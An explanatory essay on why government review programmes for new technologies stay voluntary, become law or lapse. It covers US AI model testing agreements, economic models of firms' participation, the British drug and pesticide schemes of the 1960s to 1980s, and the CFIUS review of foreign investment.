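# Voluntary and mandatory government review of new technologies: why some programmes become law and others lapse

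## What a voluntary government review is, and why firms accept one

A voluntary review programme is a standing arrangement in which a government body examines products, business deals or research that the law does not require anyone to submit. Governments have run such programmes for medicines, pesticides, foreign takeovers, cosmetics, cryptography research and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Some ended within about three years, others ran for thirty, and several later became compulsory.

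The American programme for AI is one example. In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

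No federal law required these companies to hand anything over. A firm that submits an unreleased product risks delay, leaks and an unwelcome finding, and it gains no licence that its competitors lack. Why firms join anyway is connected to why some programmes outlast others, because many of the reasons for joining depend on what the government might do if firms refused.

### What counts as a review

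In a government review, officials examine the technology itself, or the submitter's data about it, and form their own judgement. Industry self-regulation lacks that step because firms write the standard and arrange the checking. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes a recent case in which the White House and several leading AI companies jointly released a voluntary document that sets out a path towards a self-regulatory standard. Although the government helped release the document, it is not a review.

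Published pledges also fall outside the definition, because a company can promise future conduct without showing anybody its product. By August 2024, 16 companies had agreed to a set of AI safety commitments with the Biden administration. The testing agreements of that month went further because they let the government look at the models. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* drew this contrast at the time.

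Economists who study voluntary environmental measures use a similar classification. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, applies it to consumer products and distinguishes unilateral commitments by firms, agreements that a firm or industry negotiates with the authorities, and schemes that a public body designs and opens to individual firms. Review programmes are of the second or third kind. CAISI's agreements, each with a named developer, appear to be the negotiated kind. In Segerson's account, a firm that negotiates usually asks for something in return, such as a subsidy or a guarantee that the government will not impose mandatory standards.

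Review is mandatory when a rule requires a firm to undergo it, or to notify the government, and refusing has legal consequences. An arrangement between voluntary and mandatory review makes filing optional but gives the government a call-in power, meaning that it can open a review of something nobody submitted. The firm then has more choice over when it is reviewed than over whether it is reviewed.

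### Four outcomes

A voluntary programme can become mandatory in two ways. The legislature may write the existing practice into statute (codification), or an agency may use a legal power it already has to require what it used to request. How much agencies can require under their existing powers varies considerably.

Other programmes stay voluntary, sometimes for decades, and some lapse. Here, "lapse" means to end by closure, expiry, revocation or disuse without a replacement of equal scope. The last condition avoids counting a voluntary scheme as a failure when a compulsory one replaces it.

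The remaining outcome is a de facto mandatory programme, which is voluntary in law but hard to refuse because of other powers, contracts or pressure. It is harder to observe than the others because the legal text alone does not reveal it. In July 2026, when the White House was close to finishing its framework for reviewing AI models, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. The answer depends on what happens, or what firms believe will happen, to a company that refuses. A programme can also move between these categories over time, so any classification needs a date.

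### What a programme rests on, and how it ends

A programme's legal basis determines who can end it and how much work that takes. Whether firms must take part is a separate matter, since Congress can create a review by statute and leave filing optional.

A programme is hardest to end when its legal basis is a statute. A president cannot repeal or amend a statute alone, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* notes, quoting the Congressional Research Service. But a statute may include a sunset clause, which terminates a legal authority on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congressional inaction, which ordinarily leaves a statute in force, then ends the authority. Congress can also leave a power in place but deny the funds to use it. Appropriations acts sometimes forbid an agency to spend money on finalizing or enforcing a rule, usually for one fiscal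 year at a time. The rule remains in effect, but its practical status becomes unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024).

An agency issues regulations using power that Congress has delegated to it. It generally must publish a proposal, take and consider comments, publish the final text and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Repeal requires the same steps, because the Administrative Procedure Act defines repealing a rule as rulemaking. A new administration can more easily change or drop rules that its predecessor had not finished. Congress can overturn recent final rules faster under the Congressional Review Act. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same". For a review programme, that bar could do more damage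 than the repeal, because it prevents the agency from trying again.

Agencies can avoid most of this procedure by writing guidance, which explains how they read the law or intend to use their discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service, they can also rescind guidance without notice or comment unless a statute requires otherwise.

An executive order is quicker still. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, it has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the president holds under the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. A president can therefore order agencies to offer a review, but needs some further legal power to compel a private firm to accept it. The order of June 2026 on AI models was voluntary for companies, and OpenAI announced within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models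 before release*). Any later president may amend or revoke such an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes how three presidents in a row reversed a predecessor's order. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors in April 1992 to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in January 2009.

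Signed agreements depend on the continued consent of both sides. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in place after the change of administration in 2025, but CAISI renegotiated them to fit the new commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The renegotiation required no vote in Congress and no public comment.

An informal request for review ends without a repeal when officials stop asking or firms stop answering, and outsiders may not notice. Even a programme with a written framework can be hard for outsiders to follow. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House did not publish the testing framework it had finalized in August.

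### The firm's calculation

The economic theory of why firms join voluntary programmes comes mostly from pollution control, where regulators invite firms to cut emissions under the threat of legislation. The standard reference is *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998). *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a single firm facing a regulator and finds that an agreement that benefits both always exists. The firm generally agrees to cut emissions further when legislation is more likely.

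Segerson's food-safety paper writes out the firm's side of the choice, and the same reasoning fits a review. A firm that acts voluntarily pays a cost Cv and receives a benefit Bv (sales and goodwill) plus any subsidy S. A firm that waits faces a probability r that the regulator imposes a mandate, with cost Cm and benefit Bm. If no mandate comes, it simply keeps its ordinary revenue Bo. An accident costs the firm L. The chance of one is q with the safety measures in place and p, which is higher, without them. The firm volunteers when

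Bv + S − Cv − qL ≥ r(Bm − Cm − qL) + (1 − r)(Bo − pL).

On this account, a firm that faces no threat of a mandate and gets no subsidy volunteers only when extra sales and lower expected liability cover the cost. If a mandate is certain to follow a refusal, the firm always volunteers, because voluntary measures cost no more than compulsory ones and earn goodwill that compulsory ones don't.

Leaving accidents aside, the condition becomes much shorter. Let c be the cost of taking part, b the private benefits of joining (Bv + S − Bo) and M the net cost of a mandate (Cm − Bm + Bo). The inequality reduces to c − b ≤ r × M. Segerson assumes that a firm which volunteers escapes the mandate entirely. Joining a review programme more often just makes a mandate less likely, so r has to give way to Δp, the fall in the mandate's probability that this one firm's joining causes:

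c − b ≤ Δp × M.

A firm joins when its cost of taking part, c, minus any private benefits, is no more than the cost of the mandate multiplied by how much its own participation reduces the risk of one. For a review, c includes staff time, delay to the launch and the exposure of trade secrets.

### Five firms and the temptation to stay out

A firm may decline to join a voluntary review even when every firm would be better off if all of them joined. Suppose that five firms each face a possible mandate that would cost them 40, and that joining a review costs 6 and brings no private benefits. The chance of a mandate is 0.5 if nobody joins, and each firm that joins lowers it by 0.05. If all five join, the chance falls to 0.25, which saves each firm 10 on average, more than the 6 it spends. But a firm's own decision to join saves it only 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average, which is less than 6.

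The table shows one firm's expected cost, depending on how many of the other four firms join. The two columns on the right differ only in assuming that the chance of a mandate stays at 0.5 unless all five firms take part.

| Other firms that join | Each joiner lowers the risk: stay out | Each joiner lowers the risk: join | Any refusal keeps the risk at 0.5: stay out | Any refusal keeps the risk at 0.5: join |
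|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 26 |
| 1 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

When each firm that joins lowers the risk a little, a firm's expected loss is 4 lower if it stays out, whatever the others do. So all five stay out and each expects to lose 20, although each would expect to lose only 16 if all joined. A firm that gains from others' participation without taking part is a free rider. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005), a study of a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scheme, describes the worry that free riding is difficult to avoid in voluntary programmes.

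Private benefits can remove the problem. If joining brings a firm benefits worth 5, its net cost is 1, which is less than the 2 it gains from the lower risk, so it joins without needing to trust anyone. Governments can supply such benefits. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast an EPA programme that promised participants no relief from normal enforcement with a later one, Performance Track, which offered less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. A safe harbour, which gives legal protection to firms that submit to review, is another such benefit and can be worth far more than less frequent reporting.

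Customers are a less dependable source of benefits. Segerson separates products whose safety buyers can check in advance or learn from experience from "credence goods", whose safety they cannot judge even after repeated use. Demand for credence goods does not respond to safety, so careful firms earn nothing extra, and a firm that expects to escape part of the liability for harm will invest too little in safety. Many of the products that governments want to review, such as pesticide residues in food, fit this description. Segerson concludes that some government intervention is necessary for such goods, though an inducement or a believable threat may be enough. A published review result might be such an inducement if it gives buyers information they could not find out alone, which a secret result cannot do.

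The structure of the threat matters as much as its size. In the right-hand columns, a firm that expects the other four to join will join too, because its refusal alone would bring back the full risk. Joining costs it 16 and staying out costs 20. But doubt about a single firm can stop all of them from joining, because if any other firm is going to refuse, joining costs 26 and staying out still costs 20. Full participation and no participation are both stable, and which one results depends on what the firms expect of each other. This arrangement is easier to sustain among a few firms that can watch one another than across an industry of thousands. CAISI's announced agreements involve five developers, so a refusal by any of them would be conspicuous.

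Partial participation can also be stable. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows this with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning 100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of 4 per unit if the firms miss the target. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 and keep 64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each keeps 96. If one firm cuts to 6 and the other does nothing, the target is still met, the first firm keeps 84 and the free rider keeps 100. Neither firm wants to change its decision, since the one making the whole cut would face the tax and keep only 64 if it stopped. Full participation is not stable, because either firm could gain 4 by leaving. In the paper's general model, a subgroup of firms also takes part in the agreement and the target is still reached.

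That result applies only partly to review. A polluter can cut its emissions further to make up for a neighbour, but testing one firm's product does not make another's any better understood. Free riding therefore leaves some products unreviewed, and whether the programme can survive that depends on what the government will tolerate. If participation by four firms out of five is enough to reduce the risk of a mandate to 0.25, those four will each accept an expected cost of 16, while the fifth will face an expected cost of only 10. But a participation rate (the share of eligible firms that take part) of 80 per cent may mean little if the missing firm makes the most dangerous product. Dawson and Segerson also cite a European survey which found that small and medium-sized firms tended to free ride on agreements made through trade associations, and that this could endanger the whole agreement.

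### When the threat fades

By the same arithmetic, participation should weaken as a mandate becomes less likely. If any refusal still restores the full risk, and full participation always halves the chance of a mandate, then full participation is worth 10 to each firm when that chance starts at 0.5 but only 2 when it starts at 0.1. Participation costs each firm 6, so at 0.1 all five would refuse even if each were certain that the others would join. The break-even starting chance is 0.3. Private benefits of 4 would lower it to 0.1, and a firm whose private benefits reach 6 needs no threat. On this account, a change of government or a failed bill should do the most damage to programmes that offer participants little besides protection from legislation.

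The view that voluntary schemes need a strong regulatory threat has wide support, and Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviews the theory and statistical evidence on it. But the relation between the threat and voluntary action is not always linear. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, model an advocacy group that must pay to campaign before any bill appears. The industry, acting as one, can volunteer just enough that the campaign is no longer worth its cost, or do nothing and risk regulation.

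In their model a mandate would require abatement of 0.5, and the cost of any abatement is its square. Suppose a campaign costs the group 0.02. If a bill would pass with probability 0.05, the industry can prevent the campaign with abatement of 0.1, which costs 0.01, less than the expected cost of waiting, 0.0125. At a probability of 0.5 it would have to offer 0.46, which costs about 0.21 against 0.125 for waiting, so it offers nothing. At 0.95 a mandate is nearly certain, and the industry volunteers almost the full amount. Voluntary action can therefore end when the threat falls from high to moderate, and return in a small amount when it falls further. For a review programme, this suggests that a weak threat may leave a cheap and undemanding scheme in place where a stronger one would have produced open resistance.

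Firms also influence how likely a mandate is. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, that probability depends on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists, so a company can spend money on defeating a bill as well as on making it seem unnecessary. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers governments that turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has already made a stronger measure impossible. Firms invited to join such a programme have little to fear from refusing, so the government has to attract them with whatever private benefits it can offer.

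## British review of medicines and pesticides

British drug companies joined a voluntary review in the 1960s in the hope of avoiding a compulsory one, as firms often do. British pesticide manufacturers had joined a very similar scheme in 1957, but by 1964 they were asking the government to make it law. Parliament passed a medicines statute in 1968, and in 1971 compulsory licensing replaced the voluntary drug review, which had run for about seven years. The pesticide manufacturers did not get the law they had asked for until 1986.

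### Thalidomide and the Dunlop committee

Between 1958 and 1961 British doctors widely prescribed thalidomide, a sedative made by the German company Chemie Grünenthal and distributed in Britain by the Distillers Company. It was marketed as an entirely safe treatment for the discomforts of pregnancy, but it damaged unborn children whose mothers took it in the first trimester. According to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*, typical injuries included missing or shortened limbs, damaged eyes and ears, and malformed internal organs.

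Nobody in government had approved thalidomide. Wilson explains in *Living with Drugs*, a column for The Spectator, that British law then covered a few groups of substances, such as opiates and antibiotics, and that companies marketed most other new drugs on their own responsibility. Public demand for legislation was irresistible, although Wilson doubted that any control system of the period would have stopped thalidomide, since nobody was yet thinking about drugs as a cause of foetal abnormalities.

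A sub-committee of the government's medical advisers, under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead, reported in April 1963. The majority proposed an independent expert committee to judge a new drug's toxicity tests before doctors tried it on patients, judge the clinical trials before general release, and collect reports of adverse effects afterwards. Two members dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. Ministers rejected that view, but they already had a review of drug law in hand "with a view to legislation" and did not want to wait for it (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1963). Even the majority saw the committee as a stopgap. In a passage that an MP read to the Commons, the sub-committee called legislation "urgently required" and warned that no interim measure could justify delaying it (Hansard, 17 May 1963).

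The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work at the start of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh professor of therapeutics. It had no legal powers, but the industry's trade associations promised that their members would not start clinical trials of a new drug or market it without the committee's approval. Companies submitted details of a drug's chemistry and pharmacology, along with toxicity results from animals and people. The committee's members, mostly practising doctors who served part-time, decided when limited clinical trials could begin and, later, whether the company could sell the drug.

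The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) reported that that final decision took less than three months on average, far faster than in any other country with an equally sophisticated system. Much of the speed came from informality. If something in a submission looked unsatisfactory, one of the committee's full-time assessors telephoned the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting and sending a letter.

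The committee formally turned down few drugs, though Wilson gives no count. Rejections are a poor measure of its strictness because manufacturers that could not produce enough evidence usually withdrew their applications. Wilson says companies put up with this because they knew the alternative was legislation, "and this is the last thing they want".

Firms outside the trade associations had made no promise, and the committee could not stop them from selling. In May 1965 one MP asked the health minister to supervise "small mushroom firms" that were using provisions of the Patents Act to enter the market without the facilities or experience of established companies. The MP's question referred to reports of increased toxic reactions to foreign-made antibiotics (Hansard, 1965). The minister answered that a review of medicines law was under way.

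### The Medicines Act 1968

That minister was Kenneth Robinson, who had wanted a statute from the beginning. As an opposition MP, he had accused the health ministry of "dragging its feet" on legislation (Hansard, 20 May 1963), and he took over the ministry after Labour won the October 1964 election. The Pharmaceutical Society, the pharmacists' professional body, also favoured legislation, and Hansard for 10 April 1963 identifies the dissenters' report with the Society's views. The bill still took years, and in April 1966 Robinson could promise it only "when Parliamentary time permits" (Hansard, 1966).

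When Robinson finally presented the bill in 1968, the case for it did not rest on any failure of the voluntary scheme. Hansard's *Medicines Bill* records the minister telling MPs that the industry had fully supported the scheme and that four years of experience with it had improved the bill. Dunlop's committee had itself asked for a law in its annual report for 1965, which said that the manufacturers' co-operation had kept the lack of statutory powers from hampering the committee's work, but that the arrangements should have a permanent place in legislation.

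Drug companies would probably have preferred to keep the committee, but there is little sign that they fought the bill hard, and it gave them a good deal of protection. The licensing authority could not refuse a licence because of a drug's price, and it had to consult experts before refusing one on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy. If the experts advised refusal, the applicant had 28 days to ask a new Medicines Commission to hear its case. Two members of the drug industry sat on that commission, and Dunlop agreed to chair it. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, finds that the government kept a co-operative relationship with domestic manufacturers throughout these changes.

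From 1971 a company needed a certificate before it could run clinical trials and a product licence before it could market a new drug. The authority could now judge efficacy as well as safety, and a company's advertising had to match the terms of its licence. But *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* points out that thousands of older drugs, including the hormone pregnancy test Primodos, stayed in use without further review. A committee began to assess them in 1975, after a European directive, and finished in 1990, so many were not reviewed until almost twenty years after licensing began.

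Hartley and Maynard's *Cost and Benefits* (1982), a study of the Act's costs in 1980, even discussed a return to voluntary approval. Its publisher, the Office of Health Economics, was not neutral, since the drug industry's trade association had founded it. But the licensing system did have problems that a statute could not solve. *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), which the Infected Blood Inquiry later published, found that nobody had effective overall control of the flow of work. Civil service pay for doctors and pharmacists was too low to attract experienced people, and those the department trained left for industry.

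### The pesticides scheme of 1957

British pesticide review began after seven farm workers died between 1946 and 1950 after spraying cereal crops with DNOC, a weedkiller. Russell (1992) traces the response in *Participation in the Development of UK Regulatory Policy for Pesticides*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials and industry representatives. A working party under the scientist Solly Zuckerman recommended compulsory protection for workers, and Parliament provided it in 1952. In its next report, on food, in 1953, the working party found that companies could sell a new compound without telling any official body. It recommended a duty to notify the government, with legal powers to enforce it. Two years later the group decided that the powers were not needed for the time being.

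After a two-year trial, the industry and the government's advisory committee on poisonous substances agreed on a voluntary scheme, which later became the Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme. Hansard's *Toxic Chemicals (Voluntary Notification)* (1957) announces the scheme, and Russell calls it a two-page gentleman's agreement.

A manufacturer supplied data on the product's physical, chemical and biological properties, how it worked, how long it persisted and what it broke down into. For food crops, it also had to supply data on expected residues. A scientific sub-committee examined the data and advised the main committee, and officials then cleared the product, agreed the wording of the label or asked for more field tests. The British Crop Protection Council's *Aquatic Herbicides* (2021), a reissued conference paper from the time of the scheme, describes clearance in stages, with limited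 marketing first and full-scale sale only if all went well.

The government received about 50 notifications in each of the first four years and 80 in 1961. The committee never refused a product outright, but it did set conditions, such as limits on which crops a farmer could treat. Some firms then dropped their marketing plans, possibly because the conditions had made the product unattractive. These figures come from Hansard (1962), where the minister also told MPs that no new chemical had gone on sale without clearance "so far as we are aware". Until 1962 manufacturers judged which chemicals might be hazardous enough to notify, but that year the scheme expanded to cover all new chemicals (Hansard, 5 February 1962).

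The trade associations enforced the scheme by making notification a condition of membership, and their members undertook not to sell products that officials had not cleared. Russell notes that, as a side effect, members faced no price competition from uncleared foreign products as long as they kept the rules. The government's separate list of approved products, which covered effectiveness, gave firms another reason to comply. Advisers relied on the list when recommending pesticides to farmers, and only products with safety clearance could appear on it.

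### The bill that ministers dropped in 1972

By the early 1960s the manufacturers' association was finding it difficult to enforce the scheme. Firms outside it could import cheap products without paying for tests, and members were tempted to do the same. Conservationists were also attacking organochlorines, the persistent group of insecticides that includes DDT, and the bad publicity affected the whole industry. A statute would bind every firm and make the government responsible for enforcement. Russell, drawing on earlier research, adds that the association expected little change in the clearance requirements or in its working relationship with officials. A mandate would have cost its members little and imposed the same costs on their competitors.

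The agriculture minister acknowledged in 1964 that manufacturers now wanted legislation. The advisory committee recommended compulsory licensing in 1967, mainly because a voluntary scheme could not stop uncleared imports, and officials drafted a Pesticides Bill in 1968. They then spent a long time considering whether the bill should cover uses outside farming and food storage. It was not ready until 1971, after a Conservative government with little enthusiasm for regulation had taken office.

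The pressure for legislation had also eased. The advisory committee looked again in 1971 and found that uncleared imports were few and unimportant, that most manufacturers were notifying their products and that the industry had co-operated in phasing out some uses of organochlorines. In April 1972 the minister, James Prior, abandoned the bill. According to the statement in Hansard (1972), legislation could still become essential if the scheme lost effectiveness or if new technology emerged for which voluntary control would be unsuitable.

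### What ended the scheme

Complaints about uncleared imports returned within four years. The government responded by suggesting that the industry regulate itself further, and in 1978 manufacturers, merchants and spraying contractors set up a register of distributors who promised to supply only cleared products. From January 1979 members of the British Agrochemicals Association, as the manufacturers' body was now called, would sell only to registered distributors, so a merchant who dealt in cheap uncleared imports could lose access to the main British suppliers. According to Russell, the arrangement also shut out some firms that submitted their products for clearance but belonged to no trade association.

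This gave the scheme an effective sanction, but the sanction was a collective boycott, and the European Commission objected. When an MP raised the matter in April 1983, the junior agriculture minister, Peggy Fenner, replied that the Commission was concerned with "the competition implications of our safety arrangements" and that talks were in progress. In the same exchange, she rejected tougher rules on the grounds that there was no medical or scientific case for them (Hansard, 21 April 1983). In November she told MPs that the talks did not centre on the scheme's voluntary basis, which had "served the country well" (Hansard, 16 November 1983). The minister defended the scheme again the following March (Hansard, 29 March 1984). Six weeks later, the government announced that it would give pesticide controls statutory force (Hansard, 10 May 1984).

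Ministers gave their reasons for legislating over the following year. Fenner told the Commons in June 1984 that the scheme had "not been fully effective in regulating the import of uncleared pesticides", and expressed sympathy for firms that felt undermined (Hansard, June 1984). Presenting the bill in November, Lord Belstead said that pressure from uncleared imports and the Commission's criticism had first led the government to legislate. He considered the position of suppliers untenable, because they were torn between their agreement with manufacturers and customers who wanted cheaper foreign products. Lord Walston, a farmer and a director of a company that made sprays, said in the same debate that farmers, himself included, had been buying identical pesticides in France or Belgium at much lower prices (Hansard, 22 November 1984).

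Imports alone had not been enough to produce a law. The industry had complained about them since the early 1960s, and as late as February 1983 Fenner described them in Hansard as "limited in scale". The change was that European objections now threatened the private agreement that kept imports out. If the boycott had to end, the government could either tolerate uncleared products or ban them by law. John MacGregor, who introduced the bill in the Commons in March 1985, described it in similar terms (Hansard, 1985). He said it would give the government its first power to exclude unapproved products, offer rapid clearance to imports identical to approved ones, and replace the "restrictive agreements" of the past with a clearer basis for trade. The Commission had never demanded a statute, so Fenner's denial of November 1983 is consistent with this account.

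Campaigners had less influence on the timing. Critics in Parliament had raised the issue of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T and attacked the scheme as a "voluntary secret code", but ministers had rejected their case until the spring of 1984. Even MacGregor, while replacing the scheme, praised its safety record, citing two or three deaths a year and 16 people with chemical poisoning in the farm incidents investigated in 1983. But once the government had decided to legislate, it reviewed pesticide controls as a whole, and environmental concerns had much more effect on the bill's content. By Belstead's account, controlling products at the approval stage no longer seemed enough, so the bill also covered how farmers used them. It also allowed ministers to set residue limits and to disclose some of the data that companies submitted. Opposition parties supported it in both houses.

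The *Food and Environment Protection Act 1985* (1985) let ministers prohibit the import, sale, supply, storage and use of pesticides. The *Control of Pesticides Regulations 1986* (1986) put most of this into effect on 6 October 1986 and the rest in stages up to January 1988. In July 1987 a minister reported a high level of compliance with the parts already in force (Hansard, 1987). The argument over imports continued under the new law. In 1994 a party named in court as "British Agrochemicals" challenged the government's arrangements for letting imported pesticides onto the market, and the case was still before the English courts five years later (*R v The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*, 1999).

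### Speed, compliance and secrecy

Both schemes were quick to set up and cheap to run. Specialists dealt directly with each other, and officials could change what they asked for without amending a law. Compliance seems to have been high among firms that belonged to the associations, though much of the evidence consists of assurances from ministers who were defending the schemes. Because officials relied on notification, they might never hear of a product that bypassed the scheme. The minister's "so far as we are aware" in 1962 was therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and within two years manufacturers were asking for a law, partly because of such products.

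Outsiders could check very little. Under the pesticides scheme all company data and committee proceedings were confidential, and Fenner told MPs in March 1984 that the data legally belonged to the companies, so the government could not release them without consent. Much of the real bargaining over drugs took place by telephone, and outsiders could not easily tell whether an application had been withdrawn because the product was dangerous or because it lacked evidence. Most of Dunlop's full-time assessors had worked in the industry at some point. The Spectator presents this as useful expertise. A critic could equally call it a conflict of interest, but compulsory licensing did not end the overlap, since the later system lost its trained staff to the same companies.

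### Seven years and twenty-nine

Industry preferences do not explain why the pesticides scheme lasted four times as long as the medicines scheme. Drug companies wanted to keep their voluntary review but soon lost it, while pesticide manufacturers spent years asking for a law.

Expectations at the outset mattered more. Thalidomide had led the public to demand drug legislation before Dunlop's committee existed, and both the Cohen report and the government treated the voluntary scheme as temporary. Robinson needed only parliamentary time to get a law passed. The pesticide deaths that had caused most alarm were among farm workers, whose protection the Act of 1952 had already dealt with. The review of new pesticides could therefore stay voluntary until somebody showed that it was failing, and each time critics came close, the industry or the government patched it. Russell concludes that the extra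 controls of the 1970s delayed a statutory scheme.

Chance also played a part. In 1968 the government had bills intended to make both reviews compulsory. The medicines bill passed that year, but the pesticides bill was still in draft when Labour lost the 1970 election. If it had passed on the same timetable, the voluntary pesticides scheme would have lasted little more than a decade, and the two histories would be much more similar.

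## Review of foreign investment in the United States

From 1988 an American president could block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, but for the next thirty years nobody had to report one to the government. Buyers of sensitive companies largely reported their deals anyway. The government could review an unreported takeover years after it had closed and force the buyer to sell, whereas British officials in the 1960s could not stop the sale of a drug or pesticide that had bypassed their voluntary schemes. In 2018 Congress made filing compulsory for some deals and left it voluntary for the rest.

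### From monitoring to blocking

In May 1975, President Gerald Ford issued an executive order creating the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interdepartmental committee chaired by the Treasury. Oil-exporting countries were buying large amounts of American securities, and some observers suspected political motives. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (Jackson, 2020), the committee was meant to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The executive branch was trying to avoid a mandate, as firms often are when they accept voluntary review.

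The committee could study foreign investment and advise on it, but it could not stop a deal. It met only ten times between 1975 and 1980. In the following years it looked into several takeovers, mostly at the request of the Defense Department, which had more leverage than the committee. When a Japanese firm tried to buy a maker of specialty steel in 1983, the department classified the steelmaker's metals because military aircraft contained them, and the Japanese firm withdrew its offer.

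In August 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act, which let the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover after concluding that other laws were inadequate and that "credible evidence" showed the buyer might impair national security. Until then the government could stop a takeover only if the president declared a national emergency or regulators found grounds in antitrust, environmental or securities law. President Reagan had vetoed an earlier version of the trade bill containing the amendment, partly because the text also protected "essential commerce", and Congress removed that phrase. Reagan then delegated administration of the new power to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the amendment did not mention. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush used the power to make a Chinese aerospace trading company sell MAMCO,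 a Seattle manufacturer of aircraft parts.

### Why buyers filed voluntarily

The Treasury's 1991 rules let the parties to a deal choose whether to notify the committee. Jackson explains that firms largely did so because the president could order a forced sale or take other action on an unreported deal at any time. The same is true today of deals outside the compulsory categories. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), the committee's jurisdiction to call in a transaction never expires.

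A voluntary filing began with informal talks, in which officials could raise concerns and comment on a draft notice. The buyer and the target company then submitted the notice jointly. The committee had 30 days to review it (45 since 2018) and could add a 45-day investigation, during which it might negotiate conditions, such as limits on who could see certain technology. If it could not resolve its concerns, it referred the deal to the president, who had 15 days to decide. Clearance brought a safe harbour, meaning that with few exceptions neither the committee nor the president would review the deal again, according to *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The exceptions now include a material misstatement in the filing and a material breach of the agreed conditions.

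The lack of a time limit can make filing worthwhile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that filing costs a buyer $1 million in fees and delay, that a forced sale would cost it $20 million, and that an unfiled deal has a 3 per cent chance of a forced sale each year. The expected loss in the first year is $0.6 million, which is less than the cost of filing. Over ten years, however, the chance of a forced sale rises to 26 per cent and the expected loss to about $5.3 million, so the buyer does better to file. If the target is a bakery and the yearly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the expected loss over ten years is about $0.2 million, which is too little to justify filing.

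The free-rider problem found in other voluntary programmes hardly arises here, because a safe harbour protects only the deal that the parties submitted. Each buyer can decide whether to submit a deal without guessing what other buyers will do.

However, a buyer has little incentive to file if the committee would certainly reject the deal. Suppose the deal would earn the buyer $10 million if nobody called it in. If the buyer files, it spends $1 million and gets nothing. If it doesn't file, it has a 74 per cent chance of earning the $10 million, which is worth $7.4 million, against an expected loss of $5.3 million from a forced sale. Not filing is therefore worth about $2.1 million to the buyer. As a result, a voluntary system with a call-in power attracts deals that are likely to pass and can miss some of those that officials most need to see.

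The safe harbour also had limits. In 2006 CFIUS cleared Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to buy operations at six American ports. The clearance bound the executive branch, but members of Congress still introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment, and the company sold the port operations to an American buyer. Later that year the committee cleared the French company Alcatel's purchase of Lucent, but only on terms that let it reopen the case if the companies materially failed to comply. Business groups objected because, according to Jackson, firms had filed voluntarily believing that a clearance was final.

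Congress responded to the ports affair with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which wrote the committee into statute and required it to report more to Congress. The Act still did not require anyone to file a notice with the committee.

### Kunlun and Grindr

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought a majority stake in the dating app Grindr for $93 million in 2016 and the rest in 2018, according to InsideHook's *Gay Dating App Grindr Sold by Chinese Owner for $608 million*. LexBlog cites reports that the parties submitted neither transaction to CFIUS. Kunlun avoided the cost and delay of a review, but the committee could still open one.

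The committee used that power after both deals had closed. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Forces Kunlun to Unwind 2016 Acquisition of Grindr* (2019) describes a Reuters report that the committee had told Kunlun by March 2019 that its ownership of Grindr was a national security risk. The concern was personal data, including users' private messages and HIV status. In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell the app by June 2020, and Morris (2019) reported in Fortune that the agreement also barred Kunlun from accessing members' information. Kunlun said the committee later approved a sale to the investor group San Vicente Acquisition for about $620 million, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Kunlun says US approves sale of Grindr to investor group*.

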